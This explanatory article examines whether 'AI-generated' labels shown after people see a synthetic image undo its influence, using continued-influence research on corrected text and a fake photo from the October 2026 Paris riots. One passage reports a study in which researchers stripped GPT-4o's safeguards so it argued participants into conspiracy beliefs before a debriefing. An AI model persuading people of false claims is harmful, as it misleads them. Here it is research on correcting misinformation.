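# Provenance labels on AI-generated images after exposure, and the continued influence effect

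## What a late label is and what it would mean for it to fail

A provenance label is a notice of how an image was made, such as "AI-generated". It does not indicate whether the claim the image supports is true. Platforms, uploaders and fact-checkers attach these labels to synthetic images, which are images made by generative AI, and people often see the label only after they have seen the image. Psychologists have known for decades that false statements in text continue to influence people's reasoning after a correction, a finding they call the continued influence effect. Whether synthetic images continue to influence people in a similar way after a late label is a newer question.

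A picture linked to the riots in France in October 2026 shows how a label becomes late. On 17 October Dominique Rizet, a police and justice commentator on the French news channel BFMTV, told viewers he had just read a police message saying that attackers had robbed a couple of around 80 at the Place de la République in Paris and left them almost naked. The channel had no footage of the couple. The same day an Israeli account on X posted an image of an elderly couple in their underwear. Summers's fact-check for the Australian Associated Press, *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*, cites a France 24 investigation that found this post carried an AI flag. The account's user later confirmed to the BBC that AI had generated the picture.

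Other people then shared it without the flag. On Sunday 18 October, an account called WarMonitor3 presented it as a widely circulating photo of the couple with the police who had come to help them. One post had passed three million views by 19 October, according to the French outlet TF1 Info, cited in EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026). Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), published the same day, used two public tools to find that OpenAI's software had made the image. Someone who saw WarMonitor3's post on Sunday and read the fact-check on Monday could have taken the image for a real photograph for a day.

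### Provenance labels and veracity labels

The information behind an "AI-generated" notice can come from several sources. The simplest is the uploader, who declares the image synthetic when posting it. Most social media platforms rely on users to do this, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI labels that combined focus groups with a survey.

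Embedded metadata does not depend on the uploader's honesty, because the generating tool writes a cryptographically signed record into the image file, with the tool's name, the author and the editing history. Several platforms read records in the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) format. But a screenshot does not preserve the record, and platforms that do not support the standard may remove it.

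A watermark is a pattern in an image's pixels that software can read but people cannot see. When Höltervennhoff and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no practical use of watermarks that a generator adds while it makes the image. Such watermarks are now in use. Lead Stories found SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, in the Paris picture, and listed Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and Kakao among the companies whose tools apply it.

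A detector needs no cooperation from the maker of the image. It is usually a machine-learning model that picks up traces of the generation process and returns a score for how likely the image is to be synthetic. Detectors are still less reliable on images from generators that were not in their training data.

People can also flag an image. Other users can write a note under a post, and professional fact-checkers can publish an article. Both depend on somebody noticing the image and doubting it, so they tend to appear after the image has already spread. A platform that reads a watermark or a metadata record at upload could in principle show its label to the first viewer.

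A veracity label, by contrast, marks a claim or post as false or misleading, however the accompanying picture was made. Höltervennhoff and colleagues stress that AI labels indicate only whether AI generated the content, not whether the content matches reality. All combinations occur, including true news reports illustrated with synthetic images and false captions under ordinary photographs. The researchers therefore surveyed 1,354 people using posts that paired both human-made and AI-generated images with both true and false claims.

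Readers sometimes confuse the two kinds of label, and some wordings make this more likely. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite earlier work by Epstein and colleagues, whose participants correctly associated "AI Generated" with AI-made content but took "Deepfake" or "Manipulated" to imply an intention to mislead. A platform that uses either of the latter two terms has added something close to a veracity label without checking any claim.

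Fact-checks often contain both. Full Fact's *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI* (2026) states in its verdict that the image is not real and came from artificial intelligence, and adds that no official reports confirm such an attack. In the shorter Australian verdict, Summers rates the claim that the images show scenes of riots in France "False" because they are AI-generated. This rating is a veracity label on the pictures as a record of events. A hurried reader could easily take it as a finding that nobody attacked the couple, but the Paris prosecutor's office had told journalists only that it had no reports of the attack.

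### Before, with or after the image

The same notice can reach a viewer at three moments. A forewarning comes before the content, a concurrent label appears with it, and a post-exposure label comes after the viewer has seen it. "Late label" here means a post-exposure label.

Timing depends on when a particular viewer encounters the notice, so one notice can have all three timings for different people. Followers of the Israeli account who saw the original post met a concurrent label. Followers of WarMonitor3 who later opened the Lead Stories article got a post-exposure label with substantially the same content. A person who read that article first and came across the picture on Facebook a week later had received a forewarning. This makes it harder to judge labels by observing a platform, because the date a label went up does not show who had already seen the image. Experimenters avoid the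 problem by controlling the order in which people see the image and the label.

### The continued influence effect

The standard demonstration uses a story about a warehouse fire, which people read in short instalments. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, used Johnson and Seifert's fifteen-message version. The sixth message implies that carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders contributed to the fire. The thirteenth corrects this, and readers learn that the warehouse had held no such materials. The experimenters then ask questions that require inference, such as what could have caused the fumes, and count how often the answers mention the paint or cylinders. People continue to mention them, and earlier studies found that even people who demonstrably remember the correction do this. The continued influence effect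 is this lasting effect of false information on reasoning or judgement after a clear correction. Memory researchers disagree about why it happens.

The definition of continued influence assumes that people noticed and believed the correction. A reader who skipped the thirteenth message and blames the cylinders has missed the correction, so Connor Desai and Reimers also asked their participants what the point of a police investigator's second message had been. The same check matters with images, because someone who overlooks a small "AI-generated" tag, or thinks it is mistaken, will go on trusting the picture. A larger or more credible tag might fix that. Continued influence, in which people notice the tag and believe it but still reason from the picture, would be harder to correct.

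To measure influence, researchers also need a comparison group. They can compare corrected readers with readers who saw the false detail but no correction, to see whether the correction helped, or with readers who never saw the false detail, to see whether it still has any influence. The answers of the never-exposed group are the no-exposure baseline. Corrected readers usually mention the paint and cylinders more than never-exposed readers do, but less than uncorrected readers, or in some studies about as much.

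Many experiments include only one of the two comparisons. The first experiment in Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) had 78 participants in three groups: no correction, a correction, and a correction with arson as an alternative explanation. Both corrections reduced mentions of the paint and cylinders. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, retold the fire as a series of tweets to 365 people, and every group again read the false detail. Such designs give good evidence that corrections work to some extent, but they cannot show how much of the false detail's influence remained.

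### Two questions and one measure

Discussions of late labels tend to merge two questions. The first is whether any of the image's influence survives a late label, and the second is whether a late label is worse than the same label shown with the image. To answer the first, a researcher compares people who got the label late with people who never saw the image. To answer the second, the researcher compares the late-label group with people who got the label on time, and does not strictly need a group that never saw the image.

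Whether a late label leaves some of the image's influence in place is a separate question from whether it works less well than a concurrent label. Both labels might leave the same amount of influence, in which case showing the label earlier would not help and the problem would lie with labels in general. A late label might also work better than a concurrent one and still not remove all of the influence.

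The size of the residue has a simple measure, the share of the false content's effect that survives the correction:

Residual influence = (corrected − baseline) / (uncorrected − baseline)

Suppose researchers ask people to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that rioters in Paris robbed an elderly couple. The numbers here are invented. People who never saw the picture give an average of 30. People who saw it without any label give 70, so the picture raises the average by 40 points. People who saw it and then got an "AI-generated" label give 40. Residual influence is (40 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.25, which means a quarter of the picture's effect remains after the label.

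Without the baseline, a researcher would know only that the late label brought the average down from 70 to 40. That would be a complete success if people who never saw the picture also averaged 40. A fourth group, who saw the label and the picture together, would show whether timing matters. If that group also averaged 40, the delay made no difference. An average of 32 would mean that an immediate label removes nearly all of the effect and a late one does not.

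A value of 0 means that the label has returned people's belief to where it would have been if they had never seen the image, and a value of 1 means that the label has had no effect. A value below 0 means that viewers have become more doubtful than people who never saw the image, and a value above 1 means that the label has strengthened the false belief. The measure becomes erratic when the image had little effect. If the unlabelled picture had moved the average only from 30 to 32, one point of noise in the corrected group's average would shift the result by 0.5.

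For an image like the one from Paris, the baseline should come from a group that heard Rizet's report but did not see the picture. The story was on television before the picture existed, so comparing viewers with people who had heard nothing would mix the effect of the report with that of the picture. The baseline group's average belief in the robbery may reasonably be well above zero, and a label that reduced belief to zero would lead people to a conclusion that its evidence does not support.

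### Origin, claim and judgement

The result also depends on what the researchers ask. Origin belief is a viewer's belief about how the image was made. Claim belief is whether the viewer believes the depicted or captioned event happened. A downstream judgement is a conclusion the viewer draws from the content, such as one about a person's guilt or a politician's character.

A provenance label directly addresses what a viewer believes about an image's origin. It succeeds at this if the viewer then correctly believes that AI made the image. The formula for residual influence does not apply to this belief, because people who never saw the image have no belief about its origin to serve as a baseline.

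When a label shows that an image is AI-generated, how much belief in the claim should fall depends on what else supports the claim. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined a supposed photograph of the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which was offered as proof that the two had posed together on camera. Little of that proof remained once a watermark pointed to Google's AI. The fact-checker also found that the case and document numbers visible on early versions of the image matched nothing in the US Department of Justice's Epstein files. In the Paris case, the claim had a separate, though weak, source, and EconoTimes pointed out that checks on the pictures' origin cannot determine whether the assault took place.

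People quickly based other judgements on the photo. *Fransa'da sınır tanımayan yağma! 80 yaşındaki çift bile hedef oldu* (2026), an article on the Turkish news site Haberler, reported the attack as fact on the afternoon of 18 October and said it had led to harsh criticism of President Macron and his government's security policies. IsraelInfo's *Пожилая пара в нижнем белье*, a Russian-language report from Israel, said that right-wing politicians and bloggers in France, Israel and other countries had cited the photo by the next evening. Summers found that an Australian man who thought the picture was real had called the incident humiliating for the couple and for Western civilisation.

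One of these viewers might read a fact-check and accept it. If a friend asks about the picture, she says that ChatGPT made it, so the label has succeeded on origin belief. She is also less sure than before that anyone robbed the couple. But she is as certain that the French government has lost control of the streets as she was when she thought the photograph was real. The words "AI-generated" describe the picture, and they give her no particular reason to work out which of her opinions it helped to form.

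Her certainty counts against the label only if the picture caused it. There was real looting that weekend, after which the prime minister announced local curfews, and IsraelInfo remarked that France had supplied plenty of genuine and horrifying images. She might have reached the same view of the government from the real events and images alone. Fact-checkers recorded what people posted about the couple but did not measure what those people thought a week later. To test whether the picture had a lasting effect, a researcher would have to compare viewers like her with people who had followed the same riots but never seen the couple.

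## Why corrected information lingers, and what that predicts for images

Someone who accepts that ChatGPT made the Paris picture but still judges the French government partly by it resembles the readers of the warehouse story who blame gas cylinders that were never there. Psychologists have several explanations, which place the failure at different moments: when a person takes in the correction, when she later searches her memory, when the correction makes her uneasy, or when she draws conclusions that the correction does not mention. More than one explanation can apply to the same person. For synthetic images, they lead to different predictions about which beliefs a late label will fail to correct and whether showing it sooner would have helped.

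### A gap in the mental model

People who follow an unfolding event build a representation of the whole situation in memory, which psychologists call a situation model or mental model. It contains what they have read along with their own inferences, attitudes and feelings. In the warehouse story, the paint and gas cylinders are central to the model because they explain both the toxic fumes and the explosions, and a reader who removes them is left without a cause for the fire.

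According to the model-updating account, readers avoid doing this. Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, cite earlier research suggesting that people would rather keep an inconsistent model than accept an incomplete one. So the cylinders stay in the model, and readers draw on them when asked about the fumes.

This would explain why corrections work better when they supply another cause, such as arson. Under some conditions in Kan and colleagues' experiments, readers whose correction both named the false detail and offered an alternative were no more influenced by that detail than people who had never encountered it. But such results are only indirect evidence that a mental model is responsible, since the experimenters did not examine the models themselves.

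In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) tried to measure readers' situation models. Their 435 participants read a report about a waterworks that had stopped taking water from a river full of dead fish. One source blamed a pharmaceutical company for illegally dumping toxic waste. Later, another source said there was no evidence of this and the company's factory complied with all standards. After each of these statements, participants answered nine questions about how they understood the situation, including the health risk of drinking the water and the likely legal consequences. Raters who did not know which group an answer came from scored the open answers for agreement with the accusation. Participants then spent 45 minutes on other tasks before rating statements, such as whether the company should take responsibility.

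The experimenters also varied how each source was described and when participants read the description. Each source was described as either a journalist, with an example of accurate reporting, or a blogger, with an example of misleading reporting. Half the participants read the description just before the source's statement, and the other half read it only after answering the nine questions about that statement.

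Readers who kept more of the accusation in their mental model after the retraction relied on it more 45 minutes later (a correlation of 0.57). When readers knew the sources in advance, a credible accuser made the accusation linger and a credible retractor weakened it (standardised effects of 0.35 and −0.32). When they learned about the sources afterwards, both effects were close to zero (0.03 and −0.05), even though they had the descriptions well before the final questions. Readers apparently did not revise a model they had already built. They had also trusted an accuser they knew nothing about roughly as much as a credible journalist.

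This is good evidence that the model people form while reading affects their later judgements, although it comes from a single story. It is weaker evidence that late information about a source has no effect because the model is already complete, since participants may have forgotten the descriptions. The experimenters showed the descriptions again when they asked for credibility ratings, so those ratings cannot show whether participants had remembered them. Hey and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely. Among readers who knew the sources in advance, the model formed before the retraction still directly predicted their judgements, alongside the revised model, so the retraction seems to have produced a second version of events without erasing the original.

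### A false detail that comes back alone

According to the retrieval-failure account, people store the correction properly but can fail to retrieve it when they need it. Their memory holds both the claim that there were gas cylinders and the statement that there were none. A question about fumes brings the cylinders to mind automatically, but recalling the correction takes effort.

*Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* describes an asymmetry that helps explain why corrected information lingers. Remembering that there were no gas cylinders requires thinking of gas cylinders, but a person can think of them without remembering the correction. The false detail therefore comes to mind more often and begins to feel more familiar than its correction.

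People can remember a correction and still rely on the information it corrected, so forgetting alone doesn't explain the effect. Kan and colleagues describe an early warehouse experiment by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow in which 97% of the people who relied on the false detail could state the correction accurately. This is consistent with the retrieval account, because a question about the correction reminds people of it, but they may not think of it when asked about the fumes.

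On a related view, the old and new information compete. *Can illustrating updated information help prevent the activation of outdated information?* uses the example of a story in which Terry decides to buy an oboe, then changes her mind and buys a cello. Both instruments may stay in the reader's memory, and whichever is more active guides what the reader thinks next. Strengthening the memory of the cello can suppress the memory of the oboe, but on this view nothing removes it.

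If memory matters in this way, corrections should weaken over time, and they do. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports that fact-checks changed beliefs at once, but most of the effect faded within two weeks. Reminders made it last longer. Swire-Thompson (2022) cites work by Wahlheim and colleagues in which people believed false claims less when they remembered the corrections. These findings show that remembering a correction matters, but they do not separate failed retrieval from forgetting. Only failed retrieval would explain why people who can still recite a correction continue to be influenced by the false claim.

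Both accounts suggest that thinking about the false detail and its correction together should help. Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, recorded the eye movements of 74 students as they read short news-style passages about events such as a fire. Readers put more effort into text that retracted a cause. They read faster when the retraction repeated the original claim, and the researchers interpret this to mean that the reminder made the new information easier to integrate.

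### Discomfort

A retraction can also cause discomfort, which Hey and colleagues list among the reasons people avoid removing retracted information from their mental models. On this account, people relieve the discomfort by disregarding the retraction and continuing to use the discredited detail.

In seven studies with 1,323 participants, retractions caused more discomfort when the false information fit the participant's attitudes. People who felt more discomfort then believed the false information more and relied on it more in their inferences. Because persistent belief might instead cause the discomfort, researchers ran three further studies, with 574 participants, using misattribution, in which experimenters lead people to attribute an uneasy feeling to something else. The results supported the view that discomfort causes some of the continued belief.

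A retraction can cause discomfort even when it leaves no gap in the story. A voter with plenty of other reasons to dislike a politician may still resent losing a good one. But if she relieves her discomfort by deciding that the retraction is probably wrong, she has rejected it, and continued influence in the strict sense requires her to have believed it. Discomfort probably explains some cases of rejection and some of continued influence.

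### Conclusions the correction does not mention

Suppose a newspaper reports that a man committed fraud, and readers conclude that he is dishonest and would cheat again. The newspaper then retracts the report. The retraction contradicts the claim that he committed the fraud, but not the readers' conclusion that he is dishonest, which the newspaper never printed.

Psychologists call such conclusions higher-order inferences. In *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) tested whether corrections change them. In their first study, 263 American adults read a news article about a fictional fraud, and half of them then read a correction. The researchers measured belief in the fraud and the beliefs readers had inferred from it about the subject's character and likely behaviour. The second study, with 429 Dutch adults, added evaluative beliefs about the subject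 and several correction formats. In both studies, and across the formats, corrections reversed belief in the fraud more easily than they reversed the inferred beliefs.

The results fit the account well, but everyone in the first study read the accusation, so there was no baseline for measuring residual influence. To use invented numbers, if the article raised belief in the fraud by 60 points and belief in the man's dishonesty by 20, a correction that completely erased both effects would lower the first by 60 points and the second by only 20. The correction would then seem much worse at correcting judgements of character.

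Other evidence is mixed. Van Huijstee's doctoral thesis, *As a Matter of Fact, Facts Don't Always Matter* (2026), also reports that corrections reduced belief in false claims more than they reduced negative attitudes, even when the corrections were strong and explanatory. *Did he or didn't he?* notes that some studies of retracted allegations find a lasting effect on impressions of a person while others find none. A retracted allegation may continue to affect an impression only if it fits with what else people have learned about the person. This could explain the mixed results, because many experiments present a list of unrelated behaviours.

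### Why images might differ

All of this research used written stories. There are two main reasons to think images could behave differently, and each can be used to argue that late labels will work either better or worse than corrections to text.

One is dual coding theory, which holds that people process visual and verbal information in separate systems. Shen, Kasra and O'Brien (2021), in *This photograph has been altered*, summarise the case for treating visual misinformation separately from text. A picture resembles what it depicts, whereas the link between a word and its meaning is arbitrary. People also remember a message better when it combines words with imagery than when it uses words alone. Somebody who sees the couple at the Place de la République and also thinks "they robbed an elderly couple" may store the scene as both an image and words. An "AI-generated" label consists of words,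 so she could later recall the scene without recalling the label.

The other is the realism heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people assume that an image that looks like a record of an event is one. Shen and colleagues found that people who saw unlabelled news images rated their credibility at 3.69 on a five-point scale, while people who saw the same images labelled "Un-altered" rated it at 3.72. The label made almost no difference, presumably because viewers already assumed the images were genuine. The experiment predates the spread of realistic AI-generated images, and viewers may now start with less trust.

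The heuristic makes a fake picture persuasive, but it also makes the picture's influence depend on one assumption, that a camera was there. An "AI-generated" label contradicts that assumption. With text, a reader who learns that a report of gas cylinders was wrong may still wonder why anyone mentioned them and suspect that the report was partly true. The label leaves less room for such suspicion because it explains both why the picture exists and why it is worthless as a record. On this reasoning, a label could reduce a picture's influence more than a retraction reduces a sentence's.

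A picture could also leave a larger effect than a sentence after correction, but a smaller share of its initial effect. In the earlier invented example, 10 of the Paris picture's 40 points remained after the label, a residual influence of 0.25. If a sentence raised belief by only 10 points and 5 remained after a retraction, its residual influence would be 0.5. Labels therefore do not necessarily work less well on images just because images are more persuasive at first.

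### What a bare label leaves out

A bare provenance label gives a complete alternative explanation for the image, that software produced it, but doesn't explain what happened that evening at the Place de la République. The viewer does not learn whether attackers robbed a couple with no photographer present, whether the police message was mistaken, or whether Rizet misread it.

A fact-checker can add more, as Full Fact did when it wrote that no official reports confirmed the attack. But that statement doesn't replace the false explanation with another one, as "arson" did in the warehouse experiments. Sometimes nobody can supply a replacement. If a politician never met the criminal shown beside him in a synthetic photograph, there is no other meeting to describe.

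The label also doesn't refute the claim, since people can fake a picture of a real event. It should cancel the picture as evidence, and the invented ratings used earlier for the Paris case show how far belief should then fall. The picture raised belief in the robbery from 30 to 70 out of 100. This moved the odds from 3:7 to 7:3, so viewers treated the picture as evidence that multiplied the odds by about 5.4. If a synthetic picture is equally likely to appear whether or not the robbery took place, it should leave the odds unchanged, and a viewer who accepts the label should return to 30. She might reasonably go slightly lower if she thinks people are more likely to fabricate pictures of events that never happened.

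To remove a picture's influence on her belief, a viewer has to know what she would have believed without seeing it, which is difficult even when she tries.

### Predictions for a label that comes late

Applied to images, the four accounts predict different patterns.

| Account | What a late label should leave behind | Late label compared with concurrent label | When images should do better than text |
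|---|---|---|---|
| Model updating | Belief in the event, if the image explained it | Worse, once the viewer has built a model around the image | The image only illustrates a story that makes sense without it |
| Retrieval failure | Little at first, more as the label becomes harder to recall | No built-in disadvantage | Viewers remember the label as part of the picture |
| Discomfort | Most among viewers whose attitudes the image suits | Worse, if the viewer has become attached to the image | Giving up the image costs the viewer little |
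| Higher-order inference | Judgements of people and institutions | Worse, because the viewer has already drawn conclusions | The image does not fit with anything else the viewer knows |

In the model-updating account, an image's influence after correction depends largely on whether it explains the events. The gas cylinders explain the fire, but the Paris picture doesn't explain the riots, so someone can discard it and still have a coherent understanding of the weekend. A synthetic photograph of a man setting fire to a building would be closer to the cylinders. The account therefore predicts that many viral images will have less lasting influence than the false causes in the text experiments, because they only illustrate events. It also predicts little lasting influence on a person who scrolled past after a second and never built much of a mental model.

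On the retrieval account, delay matters more. A test a few minutes after the label should find little lingering influence, since the viewer can easily recall both picture and label. Two weeks later, she may remember a vivid picture but not its two-word label. The label's format could change this. If the label runs across the picture, she sees the false content and the correction together when she sees the image again, as with the reminders in text corrections, whereas a notice in a separate article helps only if she remembers it. An unusual picture might even help, if she remembers it as "the AI one with the old couple."

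Discomfort may be a smaller problem for provenance labels than for retractions. A critic of Macron who liked the Paris picture can accept that AI made it and say that it still shows what the country has come to. Accepting the label changes very little of what she believes, so she has little reason to dispute it. If she also had to stop believing that the robbery happened, the discomfort account would predict more resistance.

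A provenance label should have the least effect on higher-order inferences, because two steps separate the image's origin from the judgement. The viewer infers from the picture that a robbery happened, and from the robbery that the government has lost control. The label addresses neither inference directly. A label shown with the image might stop her from making these inferences, whereas one shown later has to undo them. But if the coherence explanation for the mixed results on allegations is right, this problem would be limited to images that fit an existing story, such as a fake picture of disorder during real riots. A bizarre picture of a politician the viewer knows nothing about may leave no lasting impression.

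Studies of text have produced conflicting results on whether information given after exposure works. Hey and colleagues found that descriptions of a source's reliability had no effect if readers got them after the content. Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Combatting the persuasive effects of misinformation*, found that corrections after exposure reduced the effects of false claims on attitudes and intentions, while warnings beforehand did not significantly reduce them. The results may differ because people learned different things. A blogger's poor record gives readers a reason to doubt his claim, but they have to apply it themselves, whereas a correction contradicts the claim directly. An "AI-generated" label describes where the content came from, and for viewers who took the picture for a photograph, it also contradicts what they believed. A late label may hardly change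 their view of the event if they treat it as background about the source, but it may work as well as an early one if they treat it as a correction.

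## What experiments on corrected text have found

In experiments on text, corrections have left anywhere from none to most of a false claim's effect in place. How much remains seems to depend mainly on what the correction contains and what the experimenters ask afterwards. Delaying the correction has made less difference than one might expect.

### The warehouse experiments

Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave 64 University of Michigan students a booklet of thirteen messages about the warehouse fire and told them not to turn back. Two groups read in the fifth message that a closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. One group read a correction in the sixth message, saying that the closet had been empty, and the other read it in the twelfth. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty and served as the no-exposure baseline.

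The students wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and then answered questions about the fire. Ten questions required inference, such as why an insurer might refuse a claim. A coder who did not know which group each student was in counted the answers that fit a story of carelessly stored flammable materials. The control group gave 1.3 such answers on average, compared with 4.0 after the immediate correction and 3.5 after the delayed one. Over 90% of the corrected students recalled the correction, and excluding the rest did not change the pattern.

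Even the control group scored above zero, because the coder counted any mention of carelessness, and people can suspect that carelessness caused a warehouse fire without having read about gas cylinders.

Johnson and Seifert's 1994 article, the usual reference for the continued influence effect, also reports that readers drew as many inferences from the false detail after an immediate correction as after a later one. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (*I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, 2023) give the difference between corrected and never-exposed readers in one of the 1994 experiments as 1.52 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. They repeated that experiment online with 44 French speakers and confirmed the result.

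These experiments show that some influence survives correction, but without an uncorrected group they could not measure what share. *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) reports an experiment with 61 students that included such a group. Uncorrected readers gave an average of 3.88 answers that fit the false detail, and corrected readers gave 3.40, a difference that could be due to chance. Another group, who read that the closet was empty and that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders, gave 1.13. With that group as the baseline, residual influence is (3.40 − 1.13) / (3.88 − 1.13), or 0.83. By this measure, the correction removed about a sixth of the effect, although 80% of its readers could recall it.

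When the experimenters asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of all the students blamed the paint and cylinders. But the false detail was also influencing students' answers about fumes and explosions, which that question alone would not have revealed. Researchers who ask only whether people think a labelled picture is real could miss the picture's influence in the same way.

The baseline group must also not learn of the false content from the correction. As Laurent and colleagues point out, Connor Desai and Reimers gave one control group only the correction, which said that a closet reportedly containing paint and gas cylinders had been empty. This group mentioned the materials as often as people who had read both the false message and the correction. The correction may have worked completely on the people who read both, or it may have introduced the idea to those who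 read only the correction. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* found no sign that corrections on their own increase reliance on a false claim. Still, a fact-check that reprints a fake picture shows it to some readers for the first time, and those readers cannot serve as a baseline.

### What makes a correction work better

The most reliable way to improve a correction is to add an alternative explanation. In their second 1993 experiment, Johnson and Seifert gave some of 81 students a correction followed by evidence of arson, including petrol-soaked rags. These students gave an average of 2.60 answers that fit the story of careless storage, compared with 4.14 after a correction alone and 4.32 with no correction. Students who read about the arson but never about the paint and cylinders gave 2.10. Residual influence after the correction with an alternative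 was therefore about 0.23 of the influence with no correction.

Students given the arson explanation still mentioned the paint or cylinders an average of 3.25 times across the recall test and the questionnaire without noting that the claim was false. The average was 3.47 for students who received no correction and 0.29 for students who had never read the claim. The arson explanation changed how students accounted for the fire far more than how often they mentioned the materials.

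Kan and colleagues told stories as series of tweets and varied whether the correction offered an alternative to the false detail and whether it explicitly mentioned that detail. Offering an alternative consistently helped. On one of their two measures, readers who received a correction with neither feature referred to the false detail as often as those who received no correction, which is a residual influence of about 1.

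Kan and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, one by Chan and colleagues and one by Walter and Tukachinsky, which confirm that corrections work better when they supply an alternative explanation. Even then, Kan and colleagues describe complete elimination of the continued influence effect as the exception. Such meta-analyses pool bare denials with full replacement explanations, so their overall averages are a poor guide to what a two-word label would do.

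Wilkes and Leatherbarrow, who devised the warehouse story, found that false details had less continued influence when they were peripheral to the story than when they were central, according to Kan and colleagues. This fits the prediction that a picture that only illustrates an event, as the Paris picture did, will have less continued influence than one that explains it.

In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang told some readers in detail about the continued influence effect before they read a story containing information that was later retracted. These readers relied less on the retracted information but did not stop using it. Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues review this and later work in *Vaccination against misinformation* (2022) and conclude that a warning combined with an alternative explanation works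 better than either alone. Repeating a retraction helps only if people have encountered the false claim several times.

Their review also finds that a retraction's effect depends on whether people trust its source, while the source's expertise seems to add little. In their own experiment, some participants first received inoculation, which warned them about misleading arguments and rebutted examples. Inoculation reduced reliance on the false claim when the correction came from a source that was both trustworthy and expert. This suggests that who applies a label to an image matters, even when the wording is the same.

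### When little or nothing remains

Some false claims have much less influence after they are retracted. In *Did he or didn't he?* (Ecker and Rodricks, 2020), participants read a list of things a fictitious university student had done. Most were neutral, such as playing tennis, but some participants also read that he had slapped his girlfriend. After a retraction, those participants judged him as if they had never read the claim.

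*Did he or didn’t he?* reports three further experiments, each with about 300 American adults. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, one of which accused him of having an affair with his best friend's wife, kicking his dog in the head, or cutting down his neighbours' chestnut tree. Another statement, such as one about a visit to a marriage therapist, made the accusation fit with the rest. The researchers measured how likeable participants found John and how far their answers to questions about him relied on the accusation. They detected continued influence from the accusation about the dog, but not from those about the affair or the tree.

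These mixed results may be less contradictory than they look. The story about the affair lowered John's likeability by 0.74 points and the story about the dog lowered it by 1.51, and about a fifth of each loss remained after the retraction. A fifth of the smaller loss was too little for a sample of that size to detect reliably. The researchers suggest that the true effect on impressions of people may be very small, and their statistical tests could not rule out either a small effect or none. These findings may not apply to false accusations in deepfake videos, because the viewer has apparently seen the person misbehave.

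A correction can also leave belief lower than it was before the misinformation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 1,092 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. The model argued against the theory with some participants and for it with others. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory. The researchers then told these participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. In a second study of 814 people, which used the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

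After the debriefing, participants believed the theory less than they had before the misleading conversation. This was reasonable, because the debriefing gave them evidence against a theory they had already half believed, and most of the theories were false. An "AI-generated" label gives no such evidence about the event. Belief was measured straight after the debriefing, but *Debriefing works* reports fewer false memories of fake news stories, and less belief in them, a week after a detailed debriefing.

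*Enhancing misinformation correction* measured the opinions of 876 people before a piece of misinformation, after it and after a retraction. The average rose from 4.08 to 4.82 after the misinformation and fell only to 4.62 after the retraction, so nearly three-quarters of the shift remained. Asking the same people repeatedly may have encouraged them to give consistent answers, which would make the remaining shift look larger.

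The table compares these results by residual influence, calculated from the published averages and differences.

| Study and measure | Effect before correction | Effect left after correction | Residual influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Seifert, bare correction: inferences about the fire | 2.75 | 2.27 | 0.83 |
| Johnson and Seifert, correction with arson explanation: inferences about the fire | 2.22 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
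| *Enhancing misinformation correction*: opinion on an issue | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| *Did he or didn’t he?*, affair: loss of likeability | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| *Did he or didn’t he?*, dog: loss of likeability | 1.51 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| *Did he or didn’t he?*, tree: loss of likeability | 0.69 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Costello and colleagues, first study: belief in a conspiracy theory | 13.6 | −5.8 | −0.43 |

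The studies use different scales, so only the last column is comparable across rows, and even there the baselines differ. For the warehouse and for John, the baseline is a separate group that never read the false claim, while for the opinions and conspiracy theories it is the participants' own earlier answers. The figures for the affair and the tree are statistically indistinguishable from zero. With those reservations, bare corrections of the warehouse story left far more of the false claim's influence in place than retractions of the accusations against John did. The warehouse figure is therefore a poor guide to corrected text in general and to how well late labels will work.

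### Whether a late correction works less well

In the warehouse experiments, students who read a correction immediately relied on the false detail as much as those who read it six messages later, which suggests that a delay of a few minutes matters little. But both groups read the correction after the false message. To learn whether a notice works better before or alongside a claim, researchers have to test those positions too.

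*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 2,683 participants in all. People rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines on a four-point scale. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag on a separate screen just before each headline, some saw it with the headline, and some saw it just after rating the headline. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

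Tags worked best when shown after exposure, reducing misclassification a week later by 25.3% relative to the control group. Tags shown during exposure reduced it by 8.6%. Tags shown before exposure increased it by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced it by 5.7% in the other.

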